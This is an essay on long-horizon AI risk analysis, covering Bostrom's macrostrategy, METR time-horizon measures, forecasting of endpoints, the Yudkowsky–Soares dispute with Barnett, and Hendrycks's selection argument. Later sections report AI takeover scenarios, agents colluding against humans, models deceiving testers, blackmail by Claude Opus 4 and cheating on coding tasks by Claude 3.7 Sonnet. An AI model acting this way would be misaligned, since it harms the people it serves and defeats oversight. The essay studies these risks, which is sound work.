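# Long time horizons and the priority of long-run considerations in AI risk analysis

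## What it means to analyse AI risk over a long horizon

To analyse AI risk over a long horizon is to judge the dangers of advanced AI by their effects over centuries, millennia or longer. Most work on AI policy concerns the next few years, and deals with the next generation of models or round of legislation. A smaller group of researchers, many of them philosophers, asks what condition humanity will be in long after today's companies and governments have gone, and reasons back from there to what people should do now.

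Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Cost matters because people would keep their jobs, and some bargaining power, if the machines that matched them cost more than their wages. No definition of AGI is universally accepted, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers only examples of definitions because this disagreement is one of its themes. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), includes strategic thinking and scientific analysis in such work.

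An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom points out that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States might destroy modern civilisation without being an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild, making the loss temporary. A regime that nobody could ever remove, and that blocked nearly everything good humanity might have achieved, would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

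Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A safety measure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives. That is higher than the expected value of a measure certain to save 5,000, even though the first measure will almost certainly save nobody. Long-horizon arguments rely heavily on this arithmetic because the number of people who might live in the distant future is very large.

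Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may influence the long-term future of humanity. Bostrom pioneered it at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005 with money from the futurist James Martin. Khatchadourian (2015), in a *New Yorker* profile called *The Doomsday Invention*, likened the institute to a radar station for possible futures. Bostrom had set out its founding idea in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that a civilisation able to spread through space could use such vast resources that any delay wastes a great deal, but that losing the future altogether would be far worse, so safety should come before speed. The word "macrostrategy" came later, according to Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute and wrote a history as its epitaph, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He describes much of the research as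 a search for "crucial considerations", facts that would radically change the worth of a plan, like a walker's discovery that her map is upside down.

AI was at first one topic among several. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg acknowledges that the programme rested on a bet that people could study long-term outcomes with some rigour and that such study would help them decide what to do. The institute also researched whether that bet was sound. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

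### One question at 5, 50 and 5,000 years

Take the question "who or what will control the world's resources after AGI?", and count the years from the day AGI arrives.

An analyst considering the world five years after AGI wants to know who controls resources such as chips, power stations, land and money. That means asking which company built the system, who holds its shares and whether Washington or Beijing has taken charge of it. Recent news can help answer these questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly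 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, again with great uncertainty. If that effect compounds, a modest lead could become a very large one, and it would matter a great deal who held it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Fifty years after AGI, it is much less useful to identify particular companies and states, because companies merge or fail in that time and states rewrite their constitutions. The analyst instead asks whether humans still hold most capital or AI systems have gained the right to own property, and whether governments still answer to their citizens once machines can fight wars and do the work that generates tax revenue. The company that led in 2026 still matters if it left behind something lasting, such as a law or a concentration of wealth that passed to its founders'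 heirs.

Five thousand years from now is about as distant as the start of recorded history. Questions about Anthropic no longer make sense on that horizon, and even "government" and "property" may be the wrong words. We can still ask whether humans or their descendants will exist at all, whether one power or many will rule, and whose values will decide how the available matter and energy are used, which may by then include other star systems. Bostrom's list of fundamental questions includes similar ones: whether life that began on Earth will die out, whether it will colonise the galaxy, and whether machine intelligence will overtake biological intelligence.

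He describes the method as abstraction. Nobody could study everything that will ever happen to anyone, so someone studying humanity's future sets aside details and short-term fluctuations and keeps the basic features of the human condition. This makes the question about resources shorter, but not obviously easier. An analyst working on the five-year version can look up who owns what today, while no comparable record exists for the year 7000.

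### Time horizons, AI timelines and task lengths

The time horizon of an analysis is how far into the future it predicts or values outcomes. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. The timeline matters for the five-year version of the question, because the companies involved are probably already well known if AGI arrives in 2030, but a list of them made in 2026 would be almost useless if it arrives in 2060. Those thirty years make little difference to the 5,000-year version.

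Forecasters disagree sharply about timelines. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concluded from data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. Neither position settles how far ahead an analysis should look, because someone who expects AGI next year may care only about the following decade, while someone who expects it in 2100 may care about the next million years.

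People writing about AI risk have confused the question of when superhuman AI will arrive with the question of whether to work on its risks now. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) recounts how Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't assume superintelligence is imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now, and that the survey had little bearing on this.

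METR uses "time horizon" in another sense, to describe the length of tasks a model can complete rather than a distance into the future. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% task-completion time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To calculate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, fit a curve relating its success rate to the human times, and find the human time at which the curve reaches 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

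One of the measure's creators at METR (2026) stresses in a note on its limits that the figure is not the length of time an AI can work alone, because models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The figure also varies enormously with the kind of work, and he puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Forecasters extrapolate the measure to produce AI timelines, but he reports that in one well-known forecasting model, a single poorly known parameter can move the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since updated the measure to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even with tasks that take a person a year, the measure would show what AI can do now, but very little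 about who will control anything in 5,000 years.

The phrase "long-run" is also ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers on AI use "near-term" and "long-term" to mark several differences at once, including when a problem arises, how long its consequences last and how well anyone understands it. A problem can be long-term in one of these senses and near-term in another. If an AI-controlled chemical plant exploded in the year 2400 and killed its night shift, the harm would be far in the future, but the event would soon be over. A biased hiring program already in use is a present and fairly well understood problem, yet it could widen an inequality that lasts for generations. Extinction caused by AI in 2031 would be close in time and permanent in its consequences, but predictions of it are highly uncertain.

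Extinction is the risk that most concerns long-horizon analysts, and it might occur soon despite the label "long-run risk." Critics often object to the uncertainty. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so poorly understood. This objection would apply to any poorly understood harm, however long it lasted.

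### Simplicity, influence and priority

Three separate claims support looking far ahead. The simplicity claim is that questions about AI become easier to reason about as the horizon lengthens, because distant outcomes depend less on local accidents, much as a traveller's arrival can be easier to predict than her whereabouts an hour into the journey. The influence claim is that present acts change the distant future, and that people can predict the direction of the change better than by guessing, even thousands of years ahead. The priority claim is that these distant effects should weigh most in decisions. Philosophers defend the most ambitious form of this claim as strong longtermism.

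The abstract of *Macrostrategy*, a talk Bostrom (2016) gave at the Bank of England, combines three ideas that can each hold without the others, though a reader could easily accept or reject them together. Bostrom proposed to discuss the difficulties facing anyone who wants to maximise the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions, especially someone whose altruism is "time-neutral", meaning that a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs. That goal assumes that present actions have long-term consequences worth calculating, and time-neutrality supplies much of the case for putting those consequences first. Among the things such a person must think about, he lists "predictability horizons", the limits on how far ahead anyone can foresee.

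Khatchadourian notes that the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about half a billion years and will later swell into a red giant. Astronomers can predict this distant outcome far more confidently than any economist can predict next year's market for AI chips. But nothing anyone does today will alter it, so governments should not set money aside for it.

Burying nuclear waste gives the opposite result. A government that buries reactor waste under a mountain predictably changes what will be there in 5,000 years, but this doesn't make it easier to describe the society that will live there then. The distant effect also doesn't have to dominate the decision. If the waste is likely to injure very few people in the far future, the price of electricity and the safety of the workers who handle the waste may reasonably matter more.

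A case of priority on its own is harder to construct. If the distant future were so obscure that nobody could list its likely outcomes or predict that any act would change them, someone who maximises expected value might still hold that a tiny chance of helping trillions of future people outweighs a sure benefit to thousands now, by the same arithmetic that favoured the long-shot safety measure. Priority therefore doesn't require *predictable* influence, but it can make little difference to decisions without influence of some kind. If the chances of helping and of harming the distant future cancelled out exactly for every act, distant effects would give no reason to choose one act over another, however much future people mattered.

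Simplicity and influence are harder to reconcile, because the usual reason for believing one is a reason to doubt the other. A distant outcome is easy to foresee when it will be the same whatever happens along the way, but then nobody can change it by acting now. An analyst who is confident that machines will eventually do almost all work, whichever company gets there first, cannot also expect to prevent this by influencing which company does. Both claims can still be true if they concern different features of the future, or if they concern the same feature but it has only a few possible lasting outcomes and people today can affect which one occurs.

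A similar difficulty arises over shorter periods, where it is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still steer a technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain it is often too late to change them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* therefore recommends that researchers look 5 to 15 years ahead, where current trends still offer some guidance and the effects have not yet become entrenched. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants both to foresee a technology's effects and to influence them, and it means that anyone who looks 5,000 years ahead for the same purpose has to justify doing so.

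## When the end is easier to predict than the path

Distant events are usually harder to predict than near ones, but Bostrom argues that this isn't always so. In his example, it is harder to predict where a traveller will be after one hour than after five, when she will have arrived. He thinks the very distant future of humanity may also be relatively easy to predict, because the natural sciences, particularly cosmology, can study it.

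Bostrom counts the future as somewhat predictable if a forecaster can rule out even one scenario or has reason to think one outcome more likely than another. The traveller example illustrates the bolder claim that people can be *less* uncertain about a later date than about an earlier one.

Cosmology gives this claim less support than it seems to. Physicists can predict that the entropy of the universe (roughly, its disorder) will go on increasing, because it does so in every possible history. But an astronomer's forecast for a particular star assumes that nobody interferes with it. In *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that living things or machines will eventually harvest most of the stars for some use. If that is possible, we can use cosmology to work out how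 much energy there is and how fast anyone can travel to it. But people studying the long-run effects of AI hope to learn who will get there and what they will want, and cosmology can't be used to predict either.

### What the traveller's case requires

The forecast about the traveller depends on three facts. First, she stays at her destination once she arrives, at least through hour five. By hour thirty, she might have gone out to dinner or started home. Second, her journey takes less than five hours. If it could take anywhere from three hours to nine, her location at hour five would be no easier to predict than at hour one. Third, she has only one possible destination. If she might have boarded either of two trains, we could predict that she would have arrived by hour five, but not where.

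More generally, a process's distant future is easier to predict than its near future when it has only a few states that it never or hardly ever leaves, and it is likely to have reached one of them by the distant date. Mathematicians call a state that a process never leaves an absorbing state. A single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute meets these conditions. Nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it is still intact after an hour is about one in a quintillion.

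The result changes if history has two or more possible endings. Suppose that control of the world's resources is unsettled today but may settle permanently into state A, in which one power rules, or state B, in which many powers divide the world. A arrives at a rate of 2% a year and B at 1%. These rates are invented, but they let us calculate how uncertain a forecaster should be at each horizon.

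The chance that the situation is still open after *t* years is e^(−0.03*t*). A gets two-thirds of the rest of the probability and B gets one-third, because A's rate is twice B's. In information theory, the uncertainty in bits is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all possible states, where *p* is the probability of each state. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has zero.

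| Years ahead | Still open | In A | In B | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 74.1% | 17.3% | 8.6% | 1.06 |
| 35 | 35.0% | 43.3% | 21.7% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 5.0% | 63.3% | 31.7% | 1.16 |
| 300 | 0.01% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.92 |

Total uncertainty rises for about 35 years and then falls. It is the sum of uncertainty about whether the situation has settled yet and, if it has, uncertainty about whether it settled into A or B. At 10 years, the first part accounts for 0.83 of the 1.06 bits. By 300 years, that part has almost vanished, and nearly all of the remaining 0.92 bits come from the second.

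This benefit is smaller than the traveller's case suggests. A forecaster who extends her horizon from 10 years to 35 becomes less certain, and her uncertainty doesn't return to its 10-year level until she looks about 123 years ahead. Even at 5,000 years, she is less certain than she is about any date in the first seven years.

If B is impossible and A still arrives at 2% a year, uncertainty is 0.68 bits at 10 years, peaks at one bit around year 35 and falls below 0.03 bits by year 300, so the far future is easy to predict. If instead a thousand final states are equally likely, about 10 bits of uncertainty remain forever, and the far future is much harder to predict than the near future. If both original rates are a hundred times lower, a forecast for 5,000 years from now has 1.48 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum, because the process has not had time to finish.

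Now suppose that neither A nor B is absorbing, and that the world returns from either one to the open condition at a rate of 1% a year. Uncertainty about which state the world will be in on a given date then settles at 1.5 bits and stays there, because the world never reaches a final state. But we can predict that over a very long period it will spend about half its time in A, a quarter in B and a quarter in the open condition.

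### Averages and single events

People who defend long-range forecasts often point out that scientists can say something about the climate of 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months from now. The comparison is sound, but the two forecasts differ in what they predict as well as in how far ahead they look. Weather is a single event, such as rain in Lisbon on 4 March, while climate is an average over many such events. Daily variations largely cancel out in that average, just as the visits to A and B average out over thousands of years.

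A fair test of how distance affects prediction would compare forecasts of the same kind, such as the climate in 2040 and in 2100, or the weather in three days and in ten. In both pairs, the later forecast is normally worse. The climate of 2100 also depends on what people do in the meantime. The projections Bostrom cites, from the UN climate panel's 2007 report, ranged from 1.1°C to 6.4°C of warming by the end of the century, partly because nobody knew how much carbon dioxide people would emit.

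The climate comparison therefore gives little support to forecasts about who will control the world after AGI. AGI arrives once, on one planet, so there are no similar cases across which accidents could average out. If the outcome is predictable, that must be because the world reaches some state and stays there, as in the traveller example.

Bostrom's survey of humanity's possible futures can be read as a search for absorbing states, which are permanent once entered. It considers four kinds of scenario: extinction, a cycle of collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above present technology, and "posthumanity" (a radical change in the human condition through technology). Extinction is the clearest absorbing state. Because it is permanent, the chance that it has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

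Endless collapse and recovery becomes less likely as the horizon lengthens. If each cycle has a 1% chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or through a breakthrough to something more durable, the chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is below 1%. Bostrom says that the pattern will break "with probability one" unless the chance of ending it shrinks towards zero fast enough. Whether the pattern must eventually end therefore depends on how quickly that chance falls. If the chance is one-half in the first cycle, one-third in the second, one-quarter in the third and so on, it shrinks towards zero too slowly, and the pattern is still certain to end. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with every cycle, the chances add up to only 2%, and the pattern has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

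Bostrom considers the plateau somewhat more likely to last than the cycle, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might prevent change. Posthumanity, like extinction, becomes more likely with time, but he allows that a posthuman civilisation might revert to the human condition, so posthumanity is not strictly permanent.

On a long enough horizon, this leaves extinction and posthumanity as the main candidates. "Posthumanity" covers an enormous range of worlds, including some that nearly everyone alive today would hate. Bostrom conjectures that continued research will eventually yield every important capability that technology can provide, though he adds that having a capability doesn't determine whether or how people will use it. Grouping these futures under one name makes the problem resemble the two-state case and lowers the number of bits in the calculation,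 but it doesn't add to anyone's knowledge. The word "win" has the same problem in the argument about AI.

### Stockfish and the airport

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky's case for predictable endings goes back to an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, which begins with a puzzle about chess. He believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G, but he is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. Asked to predict either man's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so he would give the same answer for both. He concludes that his belief about Kasparov is a prediction about the result. He puts more probability on the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, without knowing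 which of them will occur.

He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they had started from another part of town. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

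Some readers of the essay doubted that intelligence had much to do with why the end was easier to predict than the path. One pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can calculate its bounces and gravity isn't intelligent. Others answered that a forecaster can predict where the ball will end up from how it tends to move at each point, without assuming it has a goal, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win depends on knowing that he is trying to. Another reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to changes in the weather.

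A pinball and a driver both reach predictable ends, but for different reasons, and the difference matters for AI. The pinball ends up at the bottom of the table because almost every path leads downwards. The driver reaches his destination because, like a thermostat, he corrects for disturbances, such as roadworks and wrong turns. He will fail to arrive if he changes his mind or meets an obstacle he can't get round, so a forecast of where he will end up is limited by how well the forecaster knows his aim and his ability to overcome the obstacles.

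The driver can still get around the roadworks without foreseeing them. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI made this point in a comment about chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, fairly unintelligent control systems hold it in place. So the world's unpredictability is not, by itself, a reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't steer it.

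In the book's introduction, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of the far future are a hard call, but that it is an easy call that somebody or something will put most matter to a purpose. They apply the distinction to AI in another supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using the chess program Stockfish in place of Kasparov. Stockfish plays better than any human, so we can't predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is steering towards.

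Chess meets the conditions for a predictable ending because people designed it that way. Checkmate ends the game, nearly every game finishes within a few hundred moves, and the only results are a win, a loss and a draw. The chess engine Stockfish also has a long public record of beating strong players. But its strength isn't decisive from every position, and it would lose to a competent club player if it had only a king against a king and queen.

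No rule guarantees any of this outside chess, so the analogy needs an argument that a superintelligence would behave as Stockfish does. Stockfish never abandons its aim, whatever its opponent does, and if one plan is blocked it finds another. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that any AI able to finish long, complicated tasks in a world full of surprises would need the same persistence, because otherwise it would stop at the first serious obstacle. This is plausible, and AI companies are trying to build systems that persist in this way because customers will pay for them. But it is only a reason to expect that the AI will achieve its goal, and doesn't help us predict what that goal will be.

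Although Yudkowsky and Soares consider the end an easy call, they describe the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict". In the airport story, this would be like knowing that the driver is superb but not where he wants to go. Their easy call must therefore be that almost any destination is fatal for the passengers. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of claim an antiprediction, which places an outcome outside a narrow region without placing it anywhere in particular. Predicting that a given lottery ticket will lose is another example, and it takes no special insight.

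The lottery comparison holds if humans survive in only a small share of possible futures and the AI's aims are more or less random. But developers train their systems, however clumsily, towards aims that would let humans survive, so the aims aren't random in the way a lottery draw is. The alignment problem is how close training can get to such aims, and the Stockfish example provides no evidence about that.

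### The dispute over endpoints

In an online dispute in 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett attacked both the general principle and the chess case. Yudkowsky had been telling people who complained that his theory couldn't be tested that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out. He said it reversed the usual pattern in forecasting and that Yudkowsky had given no good reason for doing so.

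Other participants offered Barnett exceptions, including the decaying atom and chemical reactions. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction, even though the short-lived compounds that form along the way are hard to observe. Barnett accepted the chemical case but said chemists have strong theoretical and experimental grounds for expecting an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world after AGI will settle into a particular state, more or less regardless of how people develop the technology. Even if someone showed that it will reach an equilibrium, they would still have to show that everyone is dead in it.

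In terms of the worked example, Barnett was asking for evidence that state A exists and is far more likely than B. That is a reasonable request. Human extinction would certainly be an absorbing state, but that doesn't mean the world is heading toward it.

He questioned the Stockfish analogy's assumption that creating AGI starts a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with all humans on one side and all AIs on the other. He suggested that the AI might not be an agent, or might not want this sort of victory. He also asked what "winning" would mean. An AI could be said to have won if it ended up with more resources than humans or if it killed every human, but humans would fare very differently in the two cases.

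In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) suggests that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly capable AI agents as well as billions of people, many of them unwilling to let any one agent take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could make a deal among themselves that leaves humans out.

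This reply supports part of the analogy. Someone watching a tournament of grandmasters and one beginner can safely predict that the beginner won't win, without knowing who will win or which players will agree to draws. But the beginner isn't harmed by losing, and being weak doesn't always leave people badly off. Luxembourg would lose a war against any of its neighbours, yet its citizens are among the richest people in the world. The definition of winning therefore matters more than the number of players. To get from "humans will not be the strongest party" to "humans will be dead", one has to show that the strongest parties will have a reason to kill humans and nothing holding them back.

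The other main demand in the dispute was that a theory that predicts an outcome should also predict at least something about the path to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky, even if she can't say what colour it is. Epidemiologists who predicted millions of Covid infections within five months also had figures for the second month. A climate forecast for 2100 that implied nothing about 2040 or 2070 would look suspicious. On this view, a theorist should be able to name some events along the way that his theory makes more likely, though he doesn't have to predict all of them.

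One participant answered with the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who inferred from the flight of birds that people could fly too, centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane. He was right that flight was possible, although early designs with bird-like wings didn't work. His forecast was based on what physics permits, and he didn't claim to know what people would use aircraft for. The example therefore supports the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence, but not a forecast of its effects. Barnett didn't dispute that claim, and he accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. He disagreed with the estimate he attributed to several people at MIRI, a chance of more than 80% that AI will kill everyone this century unless the whole world pauses its development. His own estimate was below 20%.

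One better reply is that the early signs might appear only after it is too late to act on them, so their absence now is weak evidence of safety. Another is that a prediction can test a theory only against a particular rival. The prediction that AI would become a powerful, goal-seeking agent distinguished pessimists from people who expected a passive tool, or who expected nothing much this century, but not from optimists who expected the same kind of agent and thought it would turn out well. If pessimists and these optimists predict the same events up to the last moment, the optimists' theory is no more testable than the pessimists'.

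People who ask for intermediate predictions are largely asking for rates, as the worked example helps to show. Under a theory in which only A is possible and arrives at a rate of 2% a year, there is an 18% chance that A has arrived within 10 years and an 86% chance that it has arrived within 100. A theory in which A arrives "eventually" gives no probability for either date, so no finite wait can count as evidence against it.

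### What existing AI systems can show

After the book came out, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) renewed the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They think that because the book's thesis concerns the results of current training methods, it should have consequences for the systems those methods have already produced. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use current systems every day in situations that never came up in training, yet, they wrote, people "rarely, if ever" catch one plotting to kill everyone.

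Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by existing models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They see signs of alien drives in these cases, while Barnett and colleagues see familiar human vices and point out that Hitler was human. Barnett and colleagues also reject the suggestion that a friendly model may be hiding other motives. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

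S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replied that no known model could survive without humans or take over the world, so even a model with hostile aims would have no reason to attack humanity. MIRI adds that the first systems to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their testers, tend to be bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude too early that the behaviour is harmless.

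How strongly the good behaviour of present systems counts against eventual catastrophe depends on whether catastrophe is already possible. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories: that catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and that it never occurs. After 10 years without catastrophe, she should still give the first theory 45%, and after 100 years, 12%. But if, under the first theory, catastrophe is impossible until AI passes some threshold of ability, her odds should stay even however many years pass before the threshold, because both theories predict no catastrophe in those years.

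S.K. is therefore right that peaceful behaviour by a system too weak to do otherwise is poor evidence of safety. But by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares can't draw any confidence from how weak systems behave. If their theory makes no distinctive prediction about those systems, their near-certainty must rest on the theoretical argument alone. It is also inconsistent to dismiss current models' good behaviour as uninformative while citing their bad behaviour as proof. S.K. comes close to doing this by treating GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as evidence of an alien drive.

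We can learn more from existing systems about the argument's separate premises than about its conclusion. One premise is that AIs will pursue aims more stubbornly as they get better at long tasks. Researchers can check this in each new generation of models, and MIRI thought that OpenAI's o1, which planned more than earlier models, was more tenacious. Another premise is that training fails to give AIs the aims their developers intend. Barnett and colleagues point out that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much more controllable as OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. This is good evidence that correction works while the developers are still stronger than the system.

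Whether correction would keep working after that depends on how suddenly the balance of power changes. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a gap between the last AI too weak to kill everyone and the first AI that could, and that every safety method must work on the first try once AI crosses it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, are too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world, and people can still notice and fix problems. Kraus finds no clear explanation in Yudkowsky and Soares's book of why the break should be so clean. If safety tests on each generation of models keep predicting how the next will behave, that will be evidence for a long middle period. It won't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that tests on Earth never showed whether a spacecraft would survive near Mars.

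Kraus also doubts that the end is independent of the path. The book tells a story in which an AI called Sable can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a terrible plague breaks out. Kraus thinks a real approach to superintelligence could bring job losses, scams and perhaps bioweapon attacks, which might alarm the public enough to make governments act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own.

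What MIRI's leaders propose also depends on the path. They want an international treaty to stop research that could lead to superintelligence, and a treaty can't prevent an outcome that will happen whatever anyone does. They put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if governments do not step in soon and forcefully. Their "easy call" therefore depends on what a handful of governments do over the next few years, which is hard to predict.

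## Which features of AI's future stop depending on local events

Whether governments sign a treaty on superintelligence may depend on an election or on one negotiator's health. Which company leads, which country regulates first and which design wins are also local events that could easily have gone another way. People who think such events will stop mattering in the long run have three main reasons: useful technology may arrive regardless of who works on it, competition may favour whatever spreads, and people who think carefully about ethics may end up agreeing even if they started from different views.

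### Technology that arrives whoever builds it

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that research and development "do not effectively cease". A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, rather than the particular inventions that provide them. For example, machines might one day match human researchers even if today's neural networks cannot be developed that far.

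His reason is that neglect only delays a capability. Funding affects which capabilities come first, but as instruments and general understanding improve, researchers may find an indirect route, or the neglected route may become so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Suppose every AI company went bankrupt in 2027. Chips would probably keep getting cheaper for other reasons, and biologists would keep learning how brains work, until perhaps a university department could afford the research that had bankrupted the companies.

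The conjecture applies only if research continues. Extinction would end research, a permanent collapse of civilisation might too, and either could depend on the order in which technologies arrive. For example, if people can make a deadly virus cheaply before they have a reliable defence against it, nobody may be left to develop the defence, even if one is possible. Someone who relies on the conjecture therefore has to assume that humanity, or something that carries on its research, survives such episodes.

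Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false even if research continues. First, some possible capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. This is a fairly weak worry for AGI, because human brains show that matter can think, although they don't show that engineers can build something equally good with similar resources. Second, people might never develop some technology that is within their reach, even as the rest of science continues. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an example.

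A country can give up a powerful technology for a long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on whether AGI could make some features of society permanent, recounts how Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But Japan changed course because of outsiders who had kept their guns. A worldwide ban would have no outsiders, so it would have to break down from within.

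Even so, the existence of a capability doesn't determine how people will use it, which Bostrom says may depend on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) takes up the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Nuclear weapons are a good example. Physicists somewhere would probably have worked out how to build them even without the Manhattan Project, but which country had them in 1945 mattered a great deal, and physics doesn't explain why no country has used one in war since. The conjecture is a good reason to ignore which companies are involved when asking what AI will eventually be able to do, but not when asking how people will use it.

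### Why competition might erase the starting point

Predicting whether a technology will be used requires a reason to think that the people who refuse to use it won't change the outcome. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety offers one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

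The premise about selection rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions can hold without genes. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adapt AI agents to many purposes, so the agents will vary. Developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals, so later systems resemble earlier ones. Customers will adopt some systems more widely than others. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better.

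A small calculation shows why the starting point might not matter. Suppose two kinds of AI agent share a market and the less scrupulous kind multiplies 10% faster in each generation. After *n* generations, the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents is its starting value times 1.1^*n*. If the unscrupulous kind begins with 1% of the market, it passes half after 49 generations. If it begins with only 0.01%, it takes 97. The smaller start delays it by 48 generations, but in both cases it ends up with practically the whole market. A law that kept such agents rare at the beginning would therefore delay their majority by about half a century if a generation took a year, and by less than a year if it took a week. Hendrycks thinks AI generations might take only minutes.

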